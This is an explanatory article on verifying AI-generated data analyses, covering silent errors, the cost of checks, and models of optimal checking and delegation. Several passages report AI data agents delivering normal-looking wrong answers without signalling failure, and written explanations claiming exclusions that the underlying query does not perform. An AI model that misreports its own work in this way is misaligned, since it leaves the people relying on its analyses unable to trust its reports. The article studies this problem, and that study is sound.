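# How Much to Check an AI-Generated Data Analysis: Verification Cost, Sensible Shortcuts and Complacency

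## What it takes to check an AI-generated analysis

An AI-generated analysis is a result that an AI system draws from data, together with the code or query behind it and the text or chart that reports it. Someone types a question in ordinary language, and the system finds the tables, writes and runs a query, and returns an answer. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes one such tool, which works across 70,000 datasets at OpenAI. A finance analyst there used to spend hours comparing revenue across geographies and customer groups, and now gets a chart in minutes, according to VentureBeat.

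Checking, or verification, is any work that helps to find out whether an analysis is correct, from glancing at the totals to redoing the whole analysis independently. A full check examines every step that could change the conclusion, and a partial check examines some of them. A full check can take nearly as long as the analysis itself, so people with a deadline tend to under-check, meaning they check too little to catch most errors. Sometimes that is a sensible use of their time, but judging when it is requires knowing what there is to check.

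### One analysis, step by step

Suppose an analyst has until the end of the day to recommend which sales region should get extra budget. She asks an AI system for last quarter's revenue per customer by region. The answer needs three tables: customers, orders with their amounts and status, and customers' addresses, which give the region. A minute later she has a bar chart showing West highest, a paragraph recommending West, and ninety lines of SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

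The system had to choose a definition of "customer" because the analyst's question didn't give one. Suppose West has 1,000 customers on file, of whom 800 ordered last quarter, and revenue of $960,000. East has 900 on file, of whom 850 ordered, and revenue of $918,000. East earns more per customer on file ($1,020, against $960 in West), but West earns more per customer who ordered ($1,200, against $1,080 in East). If the company means everyone on file, a query that counts only those who ordered produces the wrong recommendation.

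The next things to check are the joins, which match rows in one table to rows in another. A customer with an office and a warehouse has two rows in the address table, so joining orders to addresses duplicates each of that customer's orders and counts the revenue twice. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (Karayannidis, 2026) works through a similar error called a fan trap, in which a query joins a table of revenue by customer, sales channel and date to a table of units sold by customer, product and date, matching only on customer and date. If a customer has two channels and three products on one day, the join produces six rows, counting the revenue three times and the units twice. With one channel and one product, it produces one row and the totals are right, so a test on a small sample can easily pass.

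The filters should remove cancelled orders. If the status column contains both "cancelled" and "canceled", a filter on one spelling leaves the other in. In a similar real case, an AI system asked for the top five Nivea products in a shop's data overlooked everything under the brand name "Nivea Men". Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) used that case in a study of 22 professional analysts, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*. In another of their cases, the error was in the calculation. The system was asked how many products bought in November were returned, and it added up units instead of counting distinct products. The equivalent error in the revenue analysis would be labelling average revenue per order as "per customer".

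The chart can mislead even when every number in it is right. If the axis starts at $1,000, West's bar is two and a half times as tall as East's, although the actual difference is 11 percent. The written conclusion can also describe a calculation that was never run. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) discusses almost the same business question, about revenue per active customer by region, and points out that the query may include trial accounts even though the explanation describes them as excluded.

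All six are silent errors: the code runs, the result is plausible, and nothing signals the mistake. They make up a large part of what goes wrong. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined 580 runs in which an AI data agent called DS-STAR had scored zero on a benchmark task. In 405 of them, or 70 percent, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure, although DS-STAR already goes over its own plans and results as it works. (The 70 percent is a share of failures. It is not the chance that an analysis is wrong.)

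### The kinds of check, from cheapest to dearest

**Running the code** takes almost no effort, and the AI system has normally done it already. It exposes a missing column or a broken command, but not code that runs correctly and answers the wrong question. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) reports 174 queries that ran without error but returned the wrong result. It estimates that 60 to 70 percent of them grouped or aggregated the data at the wrong level, and that mistakes in joins and in filters made up 15 to 20 percent each. Letting the model correct itself does not solve this problem. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), self-correction removed all but one of the execution errors other than timeouts, but left the errors of meaning in place. As AI systems get better at fixing their own crashes, silent errors therefore make up a larger share of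 the mistakes that reach the analyst.

**Looking at the output** takes a few minutes and relies on what the checker already knows. One participant in the study by Gu and colleagues felt that 2,800 flights in a day was a lot and went back to the procedure. Another noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films. But $1,200 per customer is as believable as $960, so a glance at the revenue chart won't show which is correct.

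**Reconciling with a known total** means comparing a total in the output with a figure from another source. If finance has already closed the quarter, the regional revenues should add up to finance's number, and double-counted orders will push them above it. This check won't catch a wrong definition of a customer, because West and East together bring in $1,878,000 however customers are counted. A faulty table can also have totals that look right. One of Gu and colleagues' participants, checking a table of languages by film genre, said that percentages adding up to 100 within a genre would give confidence "just at a glance". According to the researchers' answer key, the faulty table added up to 100 within each genre, while the correct one did so within each language.

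A correct answer doesn't prove that the method was sound. For example, a query that is missing a filter can still return the right answer if the table has no rows that the filter would have removed. Dutta and Moharir put 100 database questions to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. With the plainest prompt, 20 answers were right, but 11 of them came from queries that failed the study's tests of the computation. The sample of 20 is small, and a few of the 11 queries may have been legitimate alternatives, because the tests compared each query with only one reference version.

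**Reading the code** shows which tables, filters and formulas the system used, but it is slow. The OpenAI engineers show a query of more than 180 lines and remark that it is hard to tell whether it joins the right tables. The code also doesn't show the data, so a join on customer number looks correct to anyone who doesn't know that some customers have two addresses. And reading the code can bias the checker toward the system's interpretation. In the returned-products case, one participant used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched.

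**Recomputing a part** might mean calculating East's figure in a spreadsheet, or tracing ten customers from their raw orders to the final number. This catches errors in the chosen part, including those that affect every region. If only West has customers with two addresses, recomputing East won't show whether the analysis handled them correctly.

**Redoing the whole analysis independently** means starting again from the question and the raw tables, without looking at the system's query. If the results differ, at least one version is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Agreement is strong evidence that the joins, filters and arithmetic are correct, but weaker evidence for anything both versions assumed, such as the meaning of "customer" or the accuracy of the order table.

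For the six errors in the revenue analysis, the cheapest useful check varies a good deal.

| Silent error | Cheapest check likely to expose it | What that depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who did not order are missing from the count | Reading the code | Knowing the company's definition |
| A second address doubles some orders | Reconciling with finance's revenue figure | A total that covers the same orders |
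| One spelling of "cancelled" escapes the filter | Reconciling, or recomputing a part from the raw table | The size of the cancelled orders |
| Revenue per order appears as revenue per customer | Looking at the output | A rough idea of the usual level |
| The chart's axis starts at $1,000 | Looking at the output | Reading the axis |
| The text claims an exclusion that the query lacks | Reading the code beside the text | Checking each claim against a line of code |

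### Why a full check can approach the cost of the work

To judge whether a computation is the right one, the checker needs an idea of what the right one would be. This point is central to Feng and Liu's (2026) *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*. "Vibe researching" is their name for research in which a person sets the direction and AI agents do most of the labor. They argue that reviewing somebody else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing one, because the reviewer has to rebuild the author's logic before judging it, whereas the writer gains that understanding along the way. They expect review to take more effort as the work gets longer and its inferences get deeper, since a reviewer who skips a layer of reasoning can miss errors that compound.

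Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, reaches a similar conclusion about scientific papers. An author has in mind a structure of claims, evidence and assumptions, and flattens it into prose. Every reader who wants to verify the paper must recover that structure separately. AI has made papers much easier to generate but has not made their structure easier to recover to the same degree. Ma adds that an AI-written paper may never have had an underlying structure to recover.

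A query is a better record than prose in that it shows exactly what the system computed, but it usually leaves out the reasons. The analyst can see that the query counts only customers who ordered. To judge whether the query is right, she has to find out how her company defines a customer, whether it assigns region by billing or delivery address, and how it counts refunds. She would have faced the same questions if she had done the analysis herself.

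Neither Feng and Liu nor Ma measured any of this, and there are reasons to think the argument overstates how much work checking takes in ordinary cases. The checker starts from a query that runs, so she doesn't have to find the tables or work through the dead ends. If she produced the same report last quarter, she already knows what the computation should be. The argument applies best to a one-off question about unfamiliar data. We would have to measure each task to know how close the work of checking an analysis comes to the work of doing it.

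Checking an analysis also takes much of the knowledge needed to produce it. Anthropic's experience with its own data suggests how much of that knowledge is missing from the tables. InfoQ (2026) reports that Claude answered 21 percent of Anthropic's analytics questions correctly without written guidance, and more than 95 percent once staff had written down their workflows and business context. Peng and Zhao (2026), in *Self-service data analytics in Slack*, write that the higher figure depends on agreed definitions of the company's data, files of analytical conventions, and a set of test questions to measure performance. A checker who lacks those definitions has to judge the query without knowledge that Claude was also missing when it scored 21 percent.

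Knowing the business is not enough either. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), researchers asked marketing and sales professionals to find mistakes in AI-generated analyses of marketing data, which came with plain-language explanations. The researchers told them repeatedly that the AI often makes mistakes. The participants still frequently missed flaws serious enough to compromise a decision, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognize. They often struggled to reason through the AI's steps and the alternatives, which is the reconstruction that Feng and Liu describe.

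### Answers that are quicker to check than to find

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an AI system's explanation helps a person decide whether to accept its recommendation only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Their main example is a maze. If the system answers only that a path exists from the entrance to the exit, a person can trust the answer, ignore it, or solve the maze. If the system also draws the path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may take an exhaustive search, but the time to check one grows only with its length. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes exponential time but checking a proposed one takes only polynomial time.

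Most explanations offer no such shortcut. A system that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the words that weighed most in its decision. Those words can all be positive even if the review ends in disappointment, and a person has to read the review to find out. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. In 21 of them, the person and the AI together did no better than whichever of the two did better alone. In three they did better, but they also did so without the explanations. In the remaining five, they did better and the explanation seemed to help. These were also the only five in which the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were in, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful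 prediction would be.

Parts of the revenue analysis are like the maze in that checking the answer is much quicker than producing it. Producing the regional figures takes three tables and ninety lines of SQL, but adding them up and comparing the sum with finance's total takes a minute. Checking whether a join has increased the number of orders is about as quick. However, a legal path proves that the maze has a solution, while a matching total doesn't prove that the regional figures are right, because some errors don't change the total. A mismatch with a comparable total does prove that something is wrong somewhere, whereas an illegal path leaves open whether the maze can be solved.

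Checking the choice of population is closer to solving a harder maze that Fok and Weld describe. The maze has three exits, the task is to say which is nearest, and the system draws a path to one of them. Following that path confirms that the exit is reachable but hardly helps with judging whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld conjecture that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. Similarly, the analyst can confirm that West earns $1,200 per ordering customer without learning whether she should count only customers who ordered. Her position is somewhat worse than in the maze, because even if she saw the result for every alternative, the tables don't show what the company means by "customer".

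Sometimes two readings of a question give the same answer, so the output doesn't show that there was a choice between them. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) describe a table with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no amount recorded. SQL's sum skips missing values, so total revenue is $100 whether or not pending orders are included. Once someone fills in $50 for the pending order, the total is $150 with it and $100 without it. To see how often different readings give the same answer, they took pairs of queries from a collection of ambiguous questions, swapped two values in one column of the data, and ran both queries again. In 424 of 1,206 eligible pairs, the two queries agreed before the swap and disagreed after it.

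The same division applies to automatic checks. Yan and colleagues built a data agent that tests each operation against recorded facts about the data. For example, it won't combine two multi-row tables without a rule for pairing their rows, and it rejects a filter on "United States" when the column's only values are "USA" and "Canada". Silent errors in transforming data affected 12.4 percent of the answers delivered by DS-STAR, but only 3.7 percent of those delivered by the new agent. Silent errors of scope or selection, which include using the wrong population, fell only from 17.6 to 15.6 percent. The new agent also searches its sources differently, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement. But the errors that barely decreased are the ones that can't be tested quickly against the data. Karayannidis wants AI systems to deliver data pipelines with machine-checkable certificates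 of correctness, but says a person must still validate the specification because no verifier can.

The analyst can therefore compare the totals in a minute and perhaps settle the definition of a customer with a call to finance, but the remaining checks would take most of the afternoon. Skipping some of them can be a good decision, but it can also be automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than a well-informed, careful observer would and missing its failures as a result. A colleague who watched her send the chart after one look at the totals could not tell whether she was being complacent or had made a sound decision to stop there.

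## When a check is worth its cost

Whether the analyst was right to stop after one look at the totals depends on what another check would have cost her and what it could have saved. A check pays when

error rate × detection rate × avoidable loss > cost of the check

The error rate is the chance that the analysis contains an error that matters to its use, and the detection rate is the chance that this check finds the error if there is one. The avoidable loss is the harm from a missed error minus the work of fixing it now. If any of the three is close to zero, the check is a waste of time. For example, adding up the regional revenues is quick, but it isn't worth doing if the only likely mistake would leave the total unchanged.

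### The revenue analysis in hours

Suppose the revenue analysis takes four hours by hand, and the analyst gets such analyses wrong 5 percent of the time. Suppose also that a wrong answer sends the extra budget to the wrong region, which takes 40 hours of work to undo. Including the time spent undoing mistakes, doing the analysis by hand then takes 4 hours plus 5 percent of 40, or 6 hours on average.

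The AI system takes a minute, which is small enough to ignore, but it is wrong 10 percent of the time. If she sends its answer on unchecked, she loses an average of 10 percent of 40 hours, or 4 hours. Using the AI system without checking therefore takes less time on average than working by hand, even though it makes twice as many errors.

Now suppose that a 20-minute check catches half of the errors, and that she spends four hours redoing any analysis in which she finds one. The check takes 0.33 hours. She has a 5 percent chance of catching an error, which adds an average of 0.2 hours of rework, and a 5 percent chance of missing one, which adds an average of 2 hours. The total is 2.53 hours. A full check that takes 3.5 hours and catches 90 percent of errors brings the total to 4.26 hours (3.5 for the check, 0.36 for rework and 0.4 for missed errors), which is slightly worse than not checking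 at all.

The ranking changes with the stakes and with the quality of the AI system:

| Expected cost in hours | AI wrong 10%, error costs 40 h | AI wrong 10%, error costs 400 h | AI wrong 1%, error costs 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6.00 | 24.00 | 6.00 |
| AI, unchecked | 4.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |
| AI, 20-minute check | 2.53 | 20.53 | 0.55 |
| AI, full check | 4.26 | 7.86 | 3.58 |

If an error would waste 400 hours, the full check is clearly the best choice. If the AI system is wrong only 1 percent of the time and an error would waste 40 hours, she should skip even the 20-minute check.

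The rule gives the same answers. In the first column the avoidable loss is 36 hours, so the 20-minute check saves an average of 10% × 50% × 36 = 1.8 hours, far more than it takes. The full check saves an average of 10% × 90% × 36 = 3.24 hours but takes 3.5 hours.

The rule is easy to misapply when there are several checks to choose from. Suppose an error wastes 60 hours. The full check now saves about 5 hours on average and takes 3.5, so it passes. But the 20-minute check already catches half of the errors, and catching 90 percent saves only another 2.2 hours on average for more than three extra hours of work. She should still stop after 20 minutes. The full check becomes better than no check when an error wastes about 43 hours, but it becomes better than the 20-minute check only at about 83 hours.

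On these figures, the full check hardly saves any time over doing the analysis by hand: 3.86 hours on average, including the occasional redo, against 4. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, a study of AI systems on document work of the kind that financial firms do, argues that a tool pays even at full review if checking is much cheaper than producing the output, as when it copies fields out of a document. If checking costs nearly as much as deciding, Ahuja says, it does not pay. That conclusion is an inference, because Ahuja measured how much of the output a person would have to review and did not time anyone reviewing it. The revenue example also suggests an exception. With a full check, 1 percent of the AI system's analyses go out wrong, compared with 5 percent of those that the analyst does by hand, so the full check beats working by hand even though it takes almost as long. (This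 assumes that she gets the redone analyses right. If she gets 5 percent of those wrong too, the full check costs 4.44 hours, which is still less than 6.)

Factory managers face the same choice when they decide whether to inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, which compares the share of bad parts with the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. If the share is above that ratio, managers should inspect every part, and if it is below, they should inspect none. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so testing would have paid if more than 1 in 100 circuits were bad. Only 15 in 100,000 were bad, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on every television.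 In another example, a department store paid $0.25 to inspect a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later, so the break-even rate was 5 mistakes in 10,000 transactions. The actual rate was 10 in 10,000, so the store was right to inspect everything.

Deming's ratio leaves out the detection rate because it assumes that inspection finds every bad part. It also assumes that the company tests the finished product and that a product with a bad part always fails. A missed defect therefore leads to one repair and never reaches a customer. The revenue analysis has no such final test, so a silent error can end up in the budget. Deming's advice not to inspect also requires the company to keep sampling enough parts to know that the defect rate is stable, a condition that applies well to AI systems.

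### The best amount of checking

So far each check has had a fixed size. In practice the analyst can also keep going for another ten minutes, and has to decide when to stop. That requires an assumption about how the detection rate grows with time. A common choice is

detection rate = 1 − e^(−as)

where s is the number of hours she spends and a measures how fast she finds errors. On this curve, if the first 20 minutes catch half of the errors, the next 20 catch half of those that remain, and so on. That corresponds to a = 2.08 per hour.

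Let p be the error rate, L the avoidable loss and c the cost of an hour of checking. The net benefit of checking for s hours is

pL(1 − e^(−as)) − cs

Checking a little longer saves losses at a rate of apLe^(−as) per hour and costs c per hour. The saving shrinks as she goes on, because she has probably found the error by now if there was one. She should stop when the two are equal, which gives

s = (1/a) ln(apL/c)

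If apL is no greater than c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best amount of checking is zero.

The chance that an analysis contains an error and checking misses it is pe^(−as). At the best stopping point this equals c/(aL), which doesn't contain p. So as long as some checking is worthwhile, the share of analyses that go out with an error doesn't depend on how often the AI system makes one.

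The revenue example shows why. Measure everything in hours, so that c = 1 and L = 36.

| Error rate of the AI system | Best checking time | Analyses that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 minutes | 1.3% |
| 10% | 58 minutes | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38 minutes | 1.3% |
| 2.5% | 18 minutes | 1.3% |
| 1% | none | 1.0% |

Every 20 minutes of checking halves the chance that an error remains undetected. If an AI system has half the error rate, she can therefore check for 20 minutes less and leave the same chance of an undetected error. In this model, a better AI system saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until she stops checking altogether. While she is still checking, fewer errors would get through only if she found them faster, an undetected error caused a larger loss, or checking cost less per hour. If a clearer layout of the query doubled the speed at which she found errors,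 the chance of an undetected error would fall from 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent.

The formula gives only a rough checking time. If the curve is fitted to the 20-minute check, the full 3.5-hour check would catch 99.9 percent of errors, but the earlier example assumed 90 percent. If the curve is fitted to the full check instead, the best checking time for a 10 percent error rate is 79 minutes, and 4.2 percent of analyses go out wrong. A single curve doesn't describe both errors that show up quickly, such as double-counted revenue, and errors that take a different kind of work to find, such as a wrong definition, and real analyses probably contain a mixture of the two.

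The result is much older than AI-generated analysis. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives it for people who check AI drafts, and credits the mathematics to Koopman's theory of search, which began with a 1946 report for the US Navy. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a software engineering version, which Goel and Okumoto published in 1981 as a rule for when to stop testing a program and release it. In that version, the expected number of faults replaces the error rate, and the extra cost of fixing a fault after release replaces the avoidable loss. The best testing time is again a logarithm above a threshold and zero below it.

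Lijo also calculates how much time a checker loses by misjudging the error rate. In his example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it means losing 600. Checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 0.85 percent. If the AI system's true error rate is above 8.5 percent, a checker who estimates it at a tenth of its true value finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra missed errors are counted. A checker who thinks the system errs ten times as often as it does loses only 7 minutes, so anyone who has to guess the rate should guess high.

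Lijo's main result assumes that the checker decides in advance how long to check and uses all of that time. If she instead stops at the first error she finds, the share of drafts that go out wrong is 0.84 percent when the AI system is wrong 2 percent of the time and 0.60 percent when it is wrong 30 percent of the time, so slightly more wrong drafts go out with the better system. The logarithmic relationship also no longer holds with differently shaped detection curves. For any curve, though, a person who overrates the AI system never checks for longer than she should, and she misses at least as many errors as she would with an accurate belief.

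Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs with nine figures from company accounts. Its instructions gave the time needed to look up one line of the accounts (3 minutes), the time lost to a missed error (600 minutes) and how often the drafts were wrong. Looking up all nine lines saves time on average if that rate is above 4.5 percent. The reviewer checked more as the stated rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything. At a rate of 5 percent, it looked up every line in 54 percent of reviews.

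The reviewer would have saved a few more minutes with one lookup than with nine or none. One lookup caught 32 percent of the errors that Lijo had planted, so at a 5 percent error rate it saves an average of 9.6 minutes and takes 3. Nine lookups save 30 minutes but take 27. The experiment couldn't show whether the share of briefs that go out wrong stays constant, because nine lookups caught every planted error.

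The experiment more directly supports the prediction about overrating the AI system. When 30 percent of the drafts were wrong but the instructions said 3 percent, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. No brief went out with a wrong figure when the instructions gave the true rate. Using the times the instructions assigned to checks and missed errors, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer was one model following instructions that included those times, so the result is not evidence about what people do.

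### Doing the work, handing it over, or handing it over and checking

The formula for the best amount of checking starts after the analyst has decided to use the AI system. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include that decision in the model. A worker chooses how much of a task to delegate to AI, from none of it to all of it, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself, and she may get it wrong as well. The chance that a delegated task ends up right is therefore

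AI's success rate + AI's error rate × detection rate × worker's own success rate

She wants a right result, but she also wants to avoid effort. The quantity that settles how much she checks is the verification surplus:

AI's error rate × detection rate × (what is at stake × worker's own success rate − cost of redoing the task) − cost of checking

"What is at stake" means the worker's benefit from success plus her loss from failure. This is the break-even rule, except that catching an error is worth less to a worker who may fail to correct it. She chooses the amount of checking that maximizes the surplus, then compares delegating the task with that much checking to doing it herself.

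Huang and colleagues prove that every worker falls into one of three regimes, depending on how efficiently she does the task by hand and how good she is at finding the AI's errors. A worker who is poor at checking does the task by hand if she is efficient at it; otherwise she delegates it and accepts the AI's output without checking it. A worker who is good enough at checking delegates the task and checks the result. The more efficient she is by hand, the better at checking she has to be before delegating is worthwhile.

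In their default example, a success is worth 8 to the worker and a failure is worth −6, a difference of 14. She gets the task right 75 percent of the time, and the AI 65 percent. The AI costs nothing to run, while doing the task by hand costs her 5 × (1 − efficiency), where efficiency runs from 0 to 1. If she delegates without checking, she saves that whole cost but loses 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 because the AI succeeds less often. The saving equals the loss when 5 × (1 − efficiency) = 1.4, or at an efficiency of 0.72.

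Two workers with efficiencies of 0.71 and 0.73 fall on either side of that threshold. Both are poor at checking (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1). The first worker's cost of doing the task by hand is 1.45, and she is better off by 0.05 if she delegates it unchecked. The second worker's cost is 1.35, and she is better off by 0.05 if she does it herself. Although their efficiencies differ by only 0.02, the first gets 65 percent of her tasks right and the second 75 percent. A similar jump occurs with checking ability. By the formulas in the paper, a worker with an efficiency of 0.8 does everything by hand if her checking ability is just below 0.35. If it is just above 0.35, she delegates everything and puts in about three quarters of the maximum checking effort.

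The switches are sudden because, for a given amount of checking, each additional percent of the task she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount. She should delegate the whole task if that amount is positive and none of it if it is negative, so a small difference in skill that changes the sign moves her best choice from one extreme to the other.

The jump depends on the payoff being linear in the share of the task delegated. Huang and colleagues also test a version where delegation has an extra cost that grows with the square of that share, representing the difficulty of fitting AI into part of a job. Workers near the boundary then delegate part of the task, and the jump becomes a gradual change. The three regimes remain, so they are the more robust result.

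Checking effort, by contrast, rises gradually from zero in the basic model as a worker gets better at checking, because the first few minutes are the most productive. But it can also jump if the first few minutes find little. Huang and colleagues show this with a detection curve that is nearly flat at first. The worker does no checking until a substantial amount is worthwhile, and then does that amount. Code review may well be like this, if Feng and Liu are right that a reviewer has to rebuild the author's logic before she can judge it. Similarly, in software testing, Awasthi and Chaudhary describe an S-shaped curve of faults found over time, which Ohba observed and attributed to faults that depend on one another. On a curve like that, a five-minute check can be worth almost nothing even when an hour's check is well worth doing.

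Deadlines and mistaken beliefs about the AI change which workers delegate without checking. In one version, Huang and colleagues give the worker a budget of 0.6 for doing or checking the task, so only workers with an efficiency of at least 0.88 can do all of it by hand. Some who would have preferred to do so delegate without checking instead. In another version, the worker believes that the AI is right 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65 percent. By the same arithmetic as before, this five-point mistake moves the threshold for unchecked delegation from 0.72 to 0.86, which changes the choice of many fairly efficient workers. The workers all choose what they believe is best for themselves, which may not be best for their employer.

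### One radiologist's figures

Huang and colleagues use data from a radiology experiment to show how an institution could fill in the model from its own records. In the experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Huang and colleagues took 38 cases read by one of these radiologists and counted a reading as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The radiologist succeeded in 44.7 percent of cases without the AI system and 39.5 percent with it, while the AI system alone succeeded in 36.8 percent.

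The radiologist took 172.5 seconds per case alone and, by the paper's estimate, 116.8 seconds with the AI system. About 10 of those seconds were for redoing cases after finding an error, which implies 106.7 seconds of checking. The paper calculates the detection rate by dividing the improvement from 36.8 to 39.5 percent by the largest improvement that perfect checking could have achieved, given that the radiologist's own readings are often wrong. By this calculation, checking caught about 9 percent of the AI system's errors.

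These numbers are much less reliable than they look. The 116.8 seconds is an adjusted figure. The radiologist's recorded time was longer with the AI system than without it, and Huang and colleagues subtracted an allowance for using the software. In the full experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions slowed radiologists by 4 percent and did not improve their average accuracy. The 9 percent depends on a single case, because 39.5 percent of 38 is 15 and 36.8 percent is 14. Huang and colleagues also excluded the cases in which the radiologist overrode a correct AI answer, so the figures leave out the harm that checking can do.

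They also did not observe how much the radiologist valued a correct diagnosis. They inferred a value of 4,646 seconds, or about 77 minutes, by assuming that 106.7 seconds was the best amount of checking. At that value, checking saves the equivalent of about 112 seconds per case, so it is only slightly better than not checking. Delegating the case and checking it is still about 189 seconds worse than reading it alone, so under the model this radiologist should not have delegated at all. The experiment can't show whether a radiologist with a free choice would have delegated, because the researchers decided which cases came with AI predictions.

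Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise maps data to parameters and does not test the model. The radiologists were also probably not doing what the model describes. A worker in the model either finds an error or doesn't, whereas the radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI system's probabilities together and combined the two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that they combined them badly, giving the AI too little weight and treating its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

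### What the calculation assumes

All these calculations assume the error rate is known. In practice the analyst's 10 percent would be a guess, or an estimate from past analyses that someone had checked thoroughly. Low rates are especially hard to establish. Lijo calculates that it takes 352 checked drafts without an error to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.85 percent.

The formulas also assume that the detection rate stays the same when the error rate changes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have severe consequences, points out that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so more accurate output can be harder to verify. Suppose that the AI system's error rate falls from 10 to 5 percent and the analyst, who now seldom finds anything, becomes half as fast at finding errors. Her best checking time falls from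 58 to 36 minutes, but even if she checks for exactly that long, the share of analyses that go out wrong doubles, from 1.3 to 2.7 percent.

The number of analyses also matters. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has made them easier to develop. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful products as before. Similarly, a company would make more errors in total if its staff kept the error rate per analysis constant and used the time they saved to produce more analyses.

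Another assumption is that the checker's mistakes are independent of the AI system's. If the query wrongly defines a "customer" as someone who ordered last quarter and the analyst uses the same definition, she will miss the error however long she spends checking. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect of shared mistakes when several AI workers vote on an answer. If each worker is wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 1.96 percent of cases. If something misleads the workers together in one case out of ten, so that each is wrong 80 percent of the time in those cases, the majority is wrong in 11.57 percent of cases overall, and even unanimous answers are wrong 10 percent of the time.

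A verifier that errs 2 percent of the time reduces those errors if the misleading cases don't affect it. If it is always wrong in the misleading cases, checking every answer leaves 11.80 percent of them wrong, slightly worse than not checking. For an analyst, someone who knows the company's definition of a customer can serve as the unaffected verifier, so a five-minute call to finance can be more useful than another hour with the query.

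Most of the calculations also leave out false alarms. If the 20-minute check wrongly led her to redo one in ten correct analyses, it would add an average of 0.36 hours. The total would then be 2.89 hours, and the check would still be the best option in the first example, but by a smaller margin.

The loss from an error is usually the hardest quantity to estimate, because a misdirected budget loses sales and goodwill as well as hours, and much of that loss may fall on people other than the analyst. But she only has to judge whether the loss lies between two thresholds. With a 10 percent error rate, the 20-minute check is better than no check if the loss is more than about 11 hours, and better than the full check if the loss is less than about 83 hours.

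Lijo recommends the same approach for deciding whether an AI tool is worth using, and applies it to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who used GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but their rate of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing the time saved by the increase in the error rate, Lijo finds that using GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

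Finally, these formulas use average losses, so a 1 percent chance of losing 4,000 hours counts the same as a certain loss of 40. A company that could absorb a loss of 40 hours but not one of 4,000 should check more than the formulas imply.

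## How long checking takes compared with doing the work

In the revenue example, the assumed times were four hours to do the analysis by hand and 3.5 hours for a full check, or 88 percent as long. If a full check took only a quarter as long as the analysis, it would be worth doing far more often. Researchers have timed both doing and checking several kinds of work, but not data analysis on its own.

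### Professional work in 44 occupations

The most direct comparison, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers office work in 44 occupations. Professionals turned their own work into test tasks for AI models, each with a request, often some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. On a set of 220 tasks, doing the work took a professional 404 minutes on average and reviewing it took 109 minutes, or 27 percent as long.

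The two averages come from different kinds of measurement. The professionals reported from memory how long the work takes, and other professionals in the same occupation checked those reports. For the review time, software recorded how long graders spent the first time they graded a task. The graders ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, so they read more than someone reviewing a single draft. But a grader can tell which of two reports is better without finding every error in either, so a full check might take longer than 109 minutes. The time needed to do the work is also uncertain, because the paper's summary statistics for the same 220 tasks give an average of 9.49 hours instead of 404 minutes. With that figure, reviewing takes only 19 percent as long as doing the work.

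Patwardhan and colleagues use these times to estimate how much faster an expert could work with an AI model. GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes per task, so an expert who used its output unread would finish 90 times as fast. (OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, rounded this kind of figure to "roughly 100x faster".) If she reviews the draft and does the task herself whenever the draft isn't good enough, her expected time is

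model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

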